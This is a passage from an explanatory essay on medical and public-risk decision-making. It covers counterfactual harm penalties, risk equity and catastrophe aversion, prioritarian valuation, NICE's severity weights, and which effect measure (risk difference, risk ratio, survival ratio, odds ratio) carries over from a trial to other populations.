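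v × b − (1 + λ) × v × h − c = v × (p0 − p1) − λ × v × h − c

This is the usual value of the risk difference minus an extra penalty on the share of people harmed, h. If λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the ordinary threshold rule returns. Otherwise, knowing both risks may not be enough, because the value also depends on h. If λ is 1 and treatment costs nothing, cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is worth between −0.48 and +0.01 per person, in units of v. Cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth between 0 and 0.01, so it can't do net harm.

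A planner who doesn't know h must choose how to handle the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider planners who limit the most they could lose compared with another policy. The table applies their rules with λ = 1 and no costs, for risks that add up to less than 100%.

| Planner compares the result with | Treat if p1 is | 50% to 49% | 20% to 12% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating nobody | At most half of p0 | No | No | Yes, just |
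| The best choice if h were known | At most two-thirds of p0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treating everybody | Below p0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the two risks add up to 100% or less, the largest possible h is p1. The first two rules then depend on the risk ratio, because p0 − p1 ≥ λ × p1 is the same condition as p1/p0 ≤ 1/(1 + λ). When the risks add up to more than 100%, the rules depend on the survival ratio instead. A planner who follows the first rule would give people simvastatin only if causing a death were at most 1.14 times as bad as failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive test, and found that the recommendations varied substantially with the weight on harm and the policy used for comparison.

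### What other data can add

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that data on what people choose for themselves can reveal more about individual responses than a trial can alone. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) works through an example based on a trial that both sides of the debate use, in which 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it. The drug could therefore harm up to 21% of patients. With λ = 2, treatment is justified only if it harms fewer than 14% (the 28-point gain divided by 2), so the trial doesn't settle whether to treat.

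Watson and Beckers then add an invented study in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 70% who take it, 40% recover, and of the 30% who decline it, 47% recover. Combined with the trial, this implies that only 10% of those who took the drug would have recovered without it, and that 70% of those who declined it would have recovered with it. The drug could therefore harm at most 10% of those who chose it and 30% of those who declined it, or 16% of everyone, which is still above 14%.

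If they also assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, the limit falls to 11.5%, and treatment is justified. The limit stays above zero because luck can still produce "harm". A patient whose chance of recovery rises from 40% to 60% might still fail to recover with the drug when they would have recovered without it.

If everyone has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a useless pill, and the two outcomes are independent, the pill counts as harming 25% of the people who take it, because they would have recovered only without it. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a value of λ chosen with fixed individual responses in mind is then stricter than intended. It is also unclear what the penalty protects patients from if the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery.

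### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Harm in this sense is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened under the option not taken. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend standard decision theory, which considers only the likely outcomes with and without treatment. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud point out that when the outcome is death, a policy that penalises counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. In the table of rules above, the most cautious planner refuses a treatment that cuts the risk of death from 20% to 12%, which would save 800 lives among 10,000 people. Treatment would also lower each patient's own risk, whatever share of patients it harms.

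Supporters can accept these deaths as a consequence of following a moral principle, as many people do when they refuse to kill one person to save five. But in that dilemma everyone can see whom the action would kill, whereas a doctor can't tell which patients a drug would harm and which it would help. The doctor can also ask each patient whether they want to take it.

Critics and supporters disagree less about what the data can prove. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that the counterfactual and standard analyses always agree on whether there is evidence of harm. This is because the lower limit on h is above zero only in a group where treatment raises the average risk, and a standard analysis would find harm there too. The two sides can still disagree about how to act when the data don't rule harm out, and the weight λ matters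 in those cases.

Gelman and Mikhaeil object that this kind of risk aversion is inconsistent, using a game of Russian roulette in which the player must choose between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. If the outcomes of the two options are independent, the safer option saves 14% of players and kills another 12% who would have survived the riskier one. Someone who counts a death caused as twice as bad as a death not prevented should therefore choose the riskier option.

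Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice with the same numbers can be reasonable. For example, a judge's use of cash bail might prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12%. The judge might give more weight to the second group because the state's coercion caused their rearrest. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory if they are defined over the outcomes of every option, including those not chosen. This answers the objection that the preferences are inconsistent, but the decision-maker still has to justify treating one option as the default, and the roulette player has no reason to treat any option that way.

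Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use an invented example about tuberculosis to raise a different problem. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 have latent disease |
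| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively resistant disease | 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have multidrug-resistant disease | 1/6 cured without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who compares two options at a time and picks the one that more patients do better with could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. Comparing expected utilities can't produce this cycle, because each option has a single expected utility. If the outcomes are scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5.

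The circle arises partly because the rule counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do. Koch and colleagues add that the ranking becomes consistent if the doctor considers each patient's outcomes under all three options at once. The drawback is that a third option can then affect how the first two compare, as with the repaired versions of difference-making.

Koch and colleagues also explain that the two risks from a trial determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option. An extra penalty on harm doesn't have this form, because it applies only to a particular combination of outcomes. With two options, any utility of this form leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility. With three or more, it can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would, and the planner can still calculate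 its expected value from the risks under each option.

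## Who carries the risk: equity and large accidents

Two policies can lead to the same number of deaths and still expose different people to the risk. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, imagine a country with two cities of 50 people each. A hurricane may destroy one city and kill everyone in it, and the government can afford either to protect one city completely or to halve the risk in both. Suppose each city faces a 10% risk. If the government protects one, people in the other still face 10%, whereas everybody faces 5% if it splits the budget. Either way, there is a 10% chance that 50 people die and a 90% chance that nobody does.

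Gajdos and colleagues think the government should split the budget, because that spreads the risk more equally. A planner whose welfare function depends only on the total number of deaths has no reason to agree, whether the function is straight or curved. A planner who wants to spread risk needs to know both cities' baseline risks as well as the risk differences. Suppose one city's risk is 10% and the other's is 5%. A cut of 5 percentage points makes the risks equal if the more dangerous city gets it, but leaves them at 10% and zero if the safer city does.

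### Keeney's theorem

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that a planner who scores policies by the number of deaths and prefers to spread risk evenly must be risk-seeking over that number.

A case with two people shows why. Their risks of death are p and q, and the two deaths are independent. Both people die with probability p × q, exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq, and otherwise nobody dies. If u(n) is the planner's utility when n people die, the expected utility is:

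u(0) + (p + q) × [u(1) − u(0)] + p × q × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

Spreading the risk evenly leaves the sum p + q unchanged but raises the product p × q. Risks of 10% and zero have a product of 0, while two risks of 5% have a product of 0.0025. The planner therefore prefers the even spread only if the last bracket is positive, that is, if u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1). A planner with that utility function would rather take an even chance of two deaths or none than one certain death. The same argument applies to any two people in a larger population, however many others die, so the whole utility function must be convex.

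Suppose that one person among 100 is certain to die and the other 99 are safe, which is as unequal as the risks can be. If each of the 100 instead had an independent risk of 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths would still be one.

| | One certain death | Independent risks of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no deaths | 0% | 36.6% |
| Chance of one death | 100% | 37.0% |
| Chance of two or more deaths | 0% | 26.4% |
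| Average harm if harm is the square root of the number of deaths | 1 | 0.77 |
| Average harm if harm is the square of the number of deaths | 1 | 1.99 |

With the square root, each further death adds less harm than the last, so the independent risks have the lower expected harm. With the square, each further death adds more harm, and the 26.4% chance of two or more deaths makes the independent risks worse than the certain death.

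Keeney also defined an aversion to catastrophes. Between two policies with the same expected number of deaths, a planner with this aversion prefers a larger chance of few deaths to a smaller chance of many. The planner must prefer one certain death to an even chance of two or none, but the wish for equality requires the opposite preference. A planner who chooses by a utility function over the number of deaths therefore cannot have both attitudes.

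The conflict depends on the deaths being independent. If a fair lottery picks exactly one of the 100 to die, everyone's risk is 1 in 100 and there is no chance of a large accident. But a planner who counts only deaths must treat this lottery the same as a policy that kills a named person, since one person dies in both. That seems a good reason for a planner who cares about equality to consider more than the number of deaths, and it weakens the theorem as an argument for risk-seeking.

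Harsanyi's theorem raised the question of whether it matters if people with equal risks die together or separately. Gajdos and colleagues point out that a planner may also care who dies with whom. In their example of a sinking boat, each passenger's risk and the probability of each number of deaths are the same under two plans, but the plans differ in who might drown alone. A planner who cares about that difference needs to know the probability of each possible group of victims.

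### What people prefer

*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) asked people to choose between the certain loss of one life, not yet identified, and independent risks for everyone in the group. According to a review, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), the group had 100 members and 100 of the 118 participants approved of the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment a few years later, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks. Support for the certain death was therefore 85% in the first study and at most 21% in the second. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the answer probably depends on how researchers put the question or whom they ask.

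Keller and Sarin also asked participants to act as a public health officer with too little serum for 100 islanders. Sharing it equally would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 participants shared the serum equally.

Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal shares make the number of deaths slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal shares and 2.96 without, a difference nobody would notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. The result is strong evidence that people want to spread risk, but we can learn very little from it about large accidents.

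Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested attitudes to large accidents more directly. The participants were lay people and hazard experts, and the accidents could kill between 1 and 100 people. In one task, participants compared pairs of gambles over numbers of deaths and stated the number that would make the two equally bad. In the other, they chose between road safety policies that led to different combinations of accident frequency and deaths. Neither group was averse to large accidents.

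Rheinberger used participants' road choices to estimate how bad they considered an accident with d deaths, modelled as d^γ. A γ above 1 would indicate aversion to large accidents, but the estimate was 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people about as bad as 4.5 accidents that kill one each. When asked for their reasons, participants said that a planner should answer for many small accidents, whereas a rare large one was a random act. Some of them may therefore have been judging the planner's blame rather than the deaths.

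Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from such studies. Thirteen show acceptance of catastrophe, three show aversion to it and three are mixed. In one of the larger samples, a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. The exceptions include a study of 22 senior French officials and one about accidents at nuclear power stations, which people particularly dread.

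These choices are hypothetical, and wording can reverse them. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by the number saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same programmes were described by the number who would die, 78% preferred the gamble. Most of the studies also put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, so they are fair evidence against giving extra weight to a bus crash or a train fire but poor evidence about a disaster that could kill millions.

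Some European regulators give large accidents extra weight. They draw a line on a graph showing how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people may happen, and reject any hazard above the line. On the usual logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A slope of 2 means it must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in aversion to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theory behind them. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives large accidents no extra weight, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed amount of money.

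### Priority for people at high risk

A planner can also favour people at high risk by applying a curve to each person instead of to the total. The role of the baseline risk then depends on whether the planner applies the curve to each person's risk or to their actual outcome.

U is a person's expected utility, and g is the prioritarian's curve, which rises at a decreasing rate. An ex ante prioritarian planner applies g to each person's U and adds up the results. An ex post prioritarian planner applies g to each person's utility in each possible outcome, adds up the results for each outcome, and then averages over the outcomes. A utilitarian planner uses no curve, so the order of adding and averaging makes no difference.

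Adler and colleagues compare these planners with cost-benefit analysis based on the value of a statistical life. This value is the most a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. As before, u(w) and v(w) are the utilities of being alive and being dead with wealth w.

| Method | Value of a small cut in one person's risk | Higher at a higher baseline risk? |
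|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | [u(w) − v(w)] / average value of a dollar | Yes |
| Utilitarian | u(w) − v(w) | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | g′(U) × [u(w) − v(w)] | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarian | g(u(w)) − g(v(w)) | No |

Willingness to pay depends on the baseline risk because of the dead-anyway effect. The ex ante prioritarian's valuation also depends on the baseline risk. A person at higher risk has a lower expected utility, where the curve g is steeper, so the same cut in risk counts for more. The utilitarian and ex post formulas contain no probabilities.

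Suppose being alive has a utility of 1, being dead has a utility of 0, and g is the square root. The ex ante planner then scores each person by the square root of their chance of survival. A one-point cut is worth:

50% to 49%: √0.51 − √0.50 = 0.0070

2% to 1%: √0.99 − √0.98 = 0.0050

If treatment costs 0.006 in these units, this planner should treat the person at 50% and not the person at 2%. The ex post planner takes the square root of the final outcomes, which leaves 1 and 0 unchanged. A person's score is therefore their chance of survival, and the cut is worth 0.01 in both cases. The risk difference is enough for the ex post planner, for the same reason as for a single patient with two possible outcomes.

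If g is the logarithm and money has no value after death, the ex ante value of a small cut in risk is 1 divided by the chance of survival. The same cut is then worth 1.96 times as much at a baseline risk of 50% as at 2%. Willingness to pay gives the same ratio among people with equal wealth, but a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same cut, whereas the ex ante value does not depend on wealth. A planner who wants to give priority to people at high risk without favouring the rich could therefore use this function.

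Adler and colleagues add that an ex ante prioritarian favours saving identified victims, such as a trapped miner who will die unless rescued, over preventing the same number of expected deaths spread thinly across a population. Many people share that preference, but many health economists consider it a bias.

Rheinberger and Treich use an old example from the economist Peter Diamond, which shows how the methods treat three risks to two people. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the second, it decides which one of them dies. In the third, one named person dies however the coin lands. The scores below use square roots, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying.

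| Method | Both live or both die | Coin picks who dies | Named person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of the share who survive | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the ex ante prioritarian thinks it is worse to condemn a named person to death than to decide who dies by tossing a coin. The planner who takes the square root of the share who survive is averse to catastrophe. The last row shows a proposal by the economist Marc Fleurbaey to replace each outcome with the level of utility that would be equally good if everyone had it. An outcome in which one person survives and the other dies then counts as a utility of only 0.25 for each, so this planner prefers that the two people share the same fate.

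Each approach has a drawback. The ex ante planner prefers tossing a coin to naming a victim, but once the coin has landed there is a named victim again, and by the same reasoning the planner should toss it again. The ex post planner avoids this problem but can overrule everyone affected. Suppose each person can take a treatment that gives an even chance of a utility of 1 or 0.2, or refuse it and have 0.55 for certain. Anyone who maximises expected utility should take the treatment, which averages 0.6. An ex post planner who averages the square roots of the utilities scores the treatment at 0.72 and the certain option at 0.74, and so refuses the treatment on their behalf. This conflict can't arise when the only possible outcomes are life and death.

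A planner who measures welfare as a concave function of total utility needs to know whose deaths would coincide, as well as each person's risk with and without the policy. In an example from Adler and colleagues, three people each have a utility of 10 if alive and 5 if dead, and welfare is the natural logarithm of their total utility. Joe has a 25% chance of dying, which a policy would remove. If the other two would die in the same event, saving Joe raises the total from 15 to 20, and the policy increases expected welfare by 0.072. If they would survive it, saving him raises the total from 25 to 30, and the policy increases expected welfare by 0.046, even though Joe's risk falls from 25% to zero in both cases.

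### NICE's severity weights

NICE advises the health service in England on new medicines. In most appraisals, it multiplies the QALYs a medicine adds by a weight of 1, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health patients lose with current care. NICE's manual defines two measures of this loss. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, minus the number that patients can expect with current care. The proportional shortfall is the absolute shortfall as a share of the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect. Both measures discount future health, so a year of health far in the future counts for less than one now.

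| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

NICE uses whichever shortfall gives the higher weight. Suppose people of the patients' age and sex can expect 10 QALYs, and a new drug adds 0.5 QALYs for an extra £20,000.

| QALYs with current care | Proportional shortfall | Weight | Weighted gain | Cost per weighted QALY |
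|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 0.50 | £40,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.2 | 0.60 | £33,333 |
| 0.4 | 96% | 1.7 | 0.85 | £23,529 |

Since April 2026, NICE's standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. On cost per QALY alone, the drug would be too expensive for the patients in the first row and acceptable for the others, though it does the same for all of them.

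The baseline here is current care rather than no treatment, so it changes when care changes. Once a medicine that NICE recommended with a severity weight becomes established practice, NICE can use it as the comparison for the next medicine. Patients then have a smaller shortfall, so the next medicine may get a lower severity weight.

NICE also calculates the shortfall using the average for the whole patient group, much as an ex ante prioritarian considers people's prospects rather than their outcomes. A disease that kills 80% of patients at once and leaves the rest in normal health has a proportional shortfall of 80%, so it gets no extra weight. A disease that takes 85% of every patient's future health gets a weight of 1.2.

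Age also affects how patients qualify for a severity weight. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues analysed 555 appraisal decisions in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*. They calculate that from the age of about 62 people can't normally lose 12 QALYs, because they can't expect to have that many left, so older patients have to qualify through the proportional measure. In the appraisals from before 2022, only patients under 20 had absolute shortfalls above 18 QALYs.

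The rule replaced an earlier one that gave a weight of about 1.7 to drugs that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. NICE set the new cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision the same, so that the total cost would not change. The numbers therefore come from a budget constraint, not from an estimate of how much more people value health gains for the severely ill.

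NICE applies its severity weights no less often than it planned, though the pharmaceutical industry complains that it applies them too rarely. The ABPI, the industry's trade association, reports that 72% of the eligible topics it tracked received no severity weight. Wailoo and colleagues found an average weight of 1.125 in 91 decisions made under the new rule, against 1.116 when they applied the weights to 464 earlier decisions, which is what NICE intended.

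In *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, the ABPI makes the narrower complaint that some drugs that met the old end-of-life criteria now get less weight. Figures from Wailoo and colleagues support this, even though NICE funded their study and employs several of its authors. Of the 81 earlier decisions that met the end-of-life criteria, 91% would have qualified for some severity weight, but only 20% for the full 1.7.

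*Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026) reports a survey of 990 people by researchers at the Office of Health Economics, with funding from the ABPI. The survey used person trade-offs, which ask how many people with a milder condition a health service would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with a more severe one. The value respondents placed on a gain rose with the proportional shortfall up to about 65% and then levelled off. Their average cut-offs for "severe" and "very severe" were about 50% and 65%, against NICE's 85% and 95%, according to *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, a summary of the same study.

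This is reasonable evidence that public concern starts well below NICE's lowest cut-off. It is weaker evidence for moving the cut-offs, because the average proportional shortfall in appraisals under the new rule is already 64%. A cut-off of 50% would probably give extra weight to most new drugs, and NICE would then have to spend more or lower its threshold.

The sharp steps are hard to defend on any view. Each QALY counts for a fifth more at a proportional shortfall of 85% but gets no extra weight at 84%. Wailoo and colleagues mention a lung cancer treatment that would probably have qualified under the old rule but got no extra weight because its shortfall was just under 85%.

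NICE reviewed the rule in 2024 and did not change it, and the 2026 manual keeps the same weights. On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new set of quality-of-life values for the EQ-5D questionnaire (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). These values are used to calculate both shortfalls, but Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, found that the switch would change the weight in only one of 39 past decisions, from 1.7 to 1.2.

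The weights may change. A public dialogue that NICE ran recommended testing whether 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match what people value. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says that the main phase of a larger study of public preferences began in January 2026. NICE expects the final report by the end of 2027.

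## Applying a study's result to other people, and what studies should report

A decision depends on the risks of the people it affects, but a study measures the risks of its participants. Trials often have strict entry criteria, so their participants can be healthier or sicker than the patients who later get the drug. The threshold rule gives the right answer only if it uses the patient's own risk difference, which has to be estimated from the trial.

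Huitfeldt and colleagues (2018) use an example to show how much the method matters. In a trial, a drug raised the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. Investigators want to predict the drug's effect in a population where 10% of people get the side effect without the drug. They can assume that one effect measure is the same in both populations, but they have to choose which.

| Measure assumed to be the same | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with the drug | Predicted rise |
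|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 15% | 5 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.515 | 14.4% | 4.4 points |
| Risk difference | 1 point | 11% | 1 point |
| Survival ratio | 0.99 | 10.9% | 0.9 points |

A patient willing to accept a rise of up to 2 points should take the drug if one of the last two rows is right and refuse it if one of the first two is. The trial's data can't show which row is right, because all four measures fit the data exactly.

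One investigator in the example notices that 10% of the new population will have the side effect anyway, so the drug can harm only the other 90%. If the drug never prevents the side effect, it harmed 1 in every 98 people it could have harmed in the trial. A constant risk ratio would mean that it harms 5 in every 90 such people in the new population, more than five times the rate. It is hard to see why people who would otherwise have been fine should be so much more vulnerable just because the side effect is more common in their population. If the rate stays at 1 in 98, the survival ratio is the measure that stays the same.

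### Russian roulette

The argument is easier to check when the mechanism is known. In an example of Huitfeldt's that Colnet and colleagues analyse, researchers who don't know how Russian roulette works run a trial of its effect on mortality. The gun has one bullet in six chambers, and a player can die from it only if nothing else would have killed them during the study. If p0 is the risk of dying from other causes, then:

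p1 = p0 + (1 − p0) / 6

The rise in risk is therefore (1 − p0)/6, which shrinks as the baseline grows. The survival ratio is 5/6 at every baseline.

Parkkinen's *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* gives a numerical example. At a baseline risk of 1%, the game raises the risk of death by 16.5 percentage points. If the researchers added that increase to a baseline of 10%, they would predict that 26.5% of players die, but the true figure is 25%, a rise of 15 points. If they instead multiplied the 90% chance of survival by 5/6, they would correctly predict 75% survival. The risk ratio does far worse, because its value of 17.5 in the first population would imply a 175% risk of death in the second.

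Parkkinen uses the example to argue against the common philosophical advice to compare the mechanism in the study and target populations. The gun is identical in both, so knowing more about it wouldn't help the researchers correct the risk difference. To do that, they would have to account for every other cause of death that differs between the populations. To use the survival ratio, they only need to look for anything that makes some people more susceptible to the gun, and count deaths among people in the target population who don't play.

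Colnet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over to another population. The overall risk difference is the average of the subgroups' risk differences, weighted by subgroup size, so researchers only need to adjust for characteristics that change the risk difference. The drugs for high blood pressure mentioned earlier cut the five-year risk of stroke by 8 points in patients with a baseline risk of 20% and by 0.6 points in those with a baseline of 1.5%. If 47% of a trial's participants are in the higher-risk group, the average reduction is about 4.1 points, but in a population where only 10% are, it is 1.34 points. A ministry that applied the trial's average to 10,000 people in that population would expect the drugs to prevent about 410 strokes, when they would prevent 134.

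The ministry can also get 134 by taking 40% of the population's overall baseline risk, 3.35%, because the risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups. This way, it doesn't need to know how many people are in each group. Colnet and colleagues' conclusion holds when the characteristics that raise the baseline don't also change the risk difference. For outcomes that either happen or don't, those characteristics often do change it, as roulette shows. Colnet and colleagues accept this. For effects that go in only one direction, they recommend the survival ratio for harmful effects and the risk ratio for beneficial ones, in both cases within each subgroup.

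### How much error a decision can tolerate

A wrong risk difference doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. Let e be the error, meaning the reduction in risk found in the trial minus the true reduction for the patient. Parkkinen shows that a patient who would accept the treatment on the trial's figure is still right to accept it if:

e < (reduction in the trial) − (c1 − c0) / [U(well) − U(ill)]

The last term is the patient's threshold, the smallest risk reduction for which they would take the drug. For the simvastatin patient, the threshold is 1 point and the trial's reduction is 1.8 points, so the trial can overstate the patient's reduction by up to 0.8 points without changing the decision. Suppose that the risk ratio of 0.878 holds for everyone. At a baseline risk of 10%, the true reduction is 1.2 points, so the error is 0.6 and the patient should still take the drug. At a baseline risk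 of 5%, the true reduction is 0.6 points, so the error is 1.2 and the trial's figure would lead the patient to take a drug they should decline. If the two options are otherwise equally good, the threshold is zero, and any error smaller than the trial's reduction leaves the decision unchanged.

Parkkinen's inequality covers patients who accept treatment when they shouldn't, but patients can also decline treatment they should accept. A patient with a threshold of 2 points would decline simvastatin based on the trial's figure. But if their baseline risk were 20%, the true reduction would be 2.4 points, and they should accept it. Declining is the right choice for this patient only if the trial understates their benefit by no more than 0.2 points.

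These margins are hard to use because anyone who knew the error exactly would already know the right risk difference. Parkkinen points out that we can still guess the error's direction from the baselines. At a higher baseline, a treatment that lowers risk probably lowers it by more percentage points, and one that raises risk probably raises it by fewer. So a patient who would accept a protective drug based on the trial's risk difference can usually accept it without further calculation if their baseline is higher than the trial's.

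### Sheps's rule

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a general answer in 1958, which was to compare the number of people a treatment affects with the number it could have affected. A treatment that prevents an illness can only help people who would otherwise have had it, so the natural measure is the risk ratio. The survival ratio is the natural measure for a treatment that causes an illness, because such a treatment can only harm people who would otherwise have escaped it.

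The algebra uses the shares of people whom treatment helps (b) and harms (h), which together make up the risk difference, b − h. When h is zero, this gives:

risk ratio = 1 − b / p0

When b is zero, it gives:

survival ratio = 1 − h / (1 − p0)

The fraction b/p0 is the treatment's success rate among people who would have fallen ill without it, and h/(1 − p0) is its rate of harm among people who would have stayed well. So the right ratio applies to another population if the corresponding rate is the same there.

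In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt and colleagues explain when to expect this. They imagine that each person either has or lacks a "switch", some combination of traits that determines whether the treatment changes their outcome. Three conditions together make the ratio stable:

- The treatment works in only one direction, so it doesn't cause the outcome in some people and prevent it in others.
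- The switch is equally common in both populations, or researchers have adjusted for whatever makes it more common in one.
- Having the switch is unrelated to a person's baseline risk.

Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of treating a streptococcal throat infection with penicillin, which can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Some people may carry a gene that makes them react to penicillin, and this gene is plausibly about as common in people with many other allergies as in people with few. If so, the survival ratio would be stable across the two groups. For the risk ratio to be stable instead, some people would need a gene that protects them from every kind of anaphylaxis as long as they avoid penicillin. They think such a gene is unrealistic because our ancestors never took penicillin, so the gene would have protected everyone who carried it and spread to the whole population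 long ago.

Penicillin also prevents rheumatic fever, a complication of the infection. Here the switch might be a strain of bacteria that the drug kills. If the strain is equally common among patients at high and low risk of the fever, the risk ratio is the same in both groups.

The choice of scale can matter a great deal for side effects. Huitfeldt and colleagues discuss an Israeli study in which the Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applied this ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, and might well advise against it. The survival ratio in the study was 0.999973, which gives a predicted risk of 1.0027% for the same patient. Together, the two ratios imply a baseline risk in the study of about 1.2 in 100,000, roughly 800 times lower than the patient's,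 so the first prediction applies the risk ratio at a baseline risk far from the one where it was estimated.

The second prediction depends on the vaccine being no more dangerous for people prone to myocarditis, which Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They recommend testing how the answer changes if people with a higher baseline risk are also more susceptible to harm from the vaccine. They expect even the highest of these estimates to be well below 3.2%.

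For the vaccine's benefit, Sheps's rule agrees with normal practice. In *Causal analysis of absolute and relative risk reductions*, Meder, Wu and Rebitschek (2025) use the same vaccine's main trial, in which 0.88% of the placebo group and 0.04% of the vaccinated group developed Covid-19. They apply the result to 1,000 health workers with a baseline risk of 10%. Subtracting the trial's risk difference of 0.84 percentage points from that baseline predicts about 92 cases if all of them are vaccinated, while cutting the baseline by the trial's relative reduction of 95% predicts 5. In a population with almost no Covid-19, subtracting 0.84 points would give a negative risk. Meder and colleagues add that a constant relative reduction is an assumption about how the vaccine works, and that the absolute reduction would carry over better for a treatment whose effect is a fixed shift in risk.

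### Where the rule fails

The rule is weaker when the outcome is death from any cause. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that no ordinary treatment guarantees survival against every cause of death, so the argument for a constant risk ratio doesn't apply. Suppose simvastatin cut coronary deaths by 18% and had no effect on other deaths. In a group with a 14.7% risk of death, of which only 2 percentage points were coronary, it would lower that risk by 0.36 points. Applying the trial's overall risk ratio of 0.878 would predict a reduction of 1.8 points. A doctor should therefore apply the risk ratio for coronary death to the coronary risk and assume the risk of other deaths is unchanged.

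Errors can be much larger when a treatment prevents the outcome in some people and causes it in others. The 2018 paper gives an example in which treatment prevents 95% of the cases that would have occurred but causes the illness in 1% of everyone else. At a baseline risk of 0.5%, it roughly doubles the risk, to 1.02%. At a baseline of 5%, it cuts the risk to 1.2%. Someone who applied any standard measure from the first population to the second would conclude that the treatment is harmful there, when it cuts the risk by about three-quarters. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson mention that amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, causes them in some people and prevents them in others. It can also scar the lungs but is much less likely to prevent scarring, so the one-direction assumption is reasonable for that outcome.

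The rule also doesn't help with comparisons that have no natural "untreated" state, such as the difference in risk between men and women. Sheps saw no general basis for choosing a denominator in such cases.

Empirical support for the rule is uneven. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Deeks as convincing evidence that the risk ratio is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but say that testing whether the survival ratio is stable for harmful effects should be a priority. Testing stability is difficult because the standard statistical tests detect variation in some measures better than in others, so a measure can look stable because the test for it is weak.

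### The dispute over the odds ratio

Doi and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, because the odds ratio is "portable" between populations with different baseline risks. They found no correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk in 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials).

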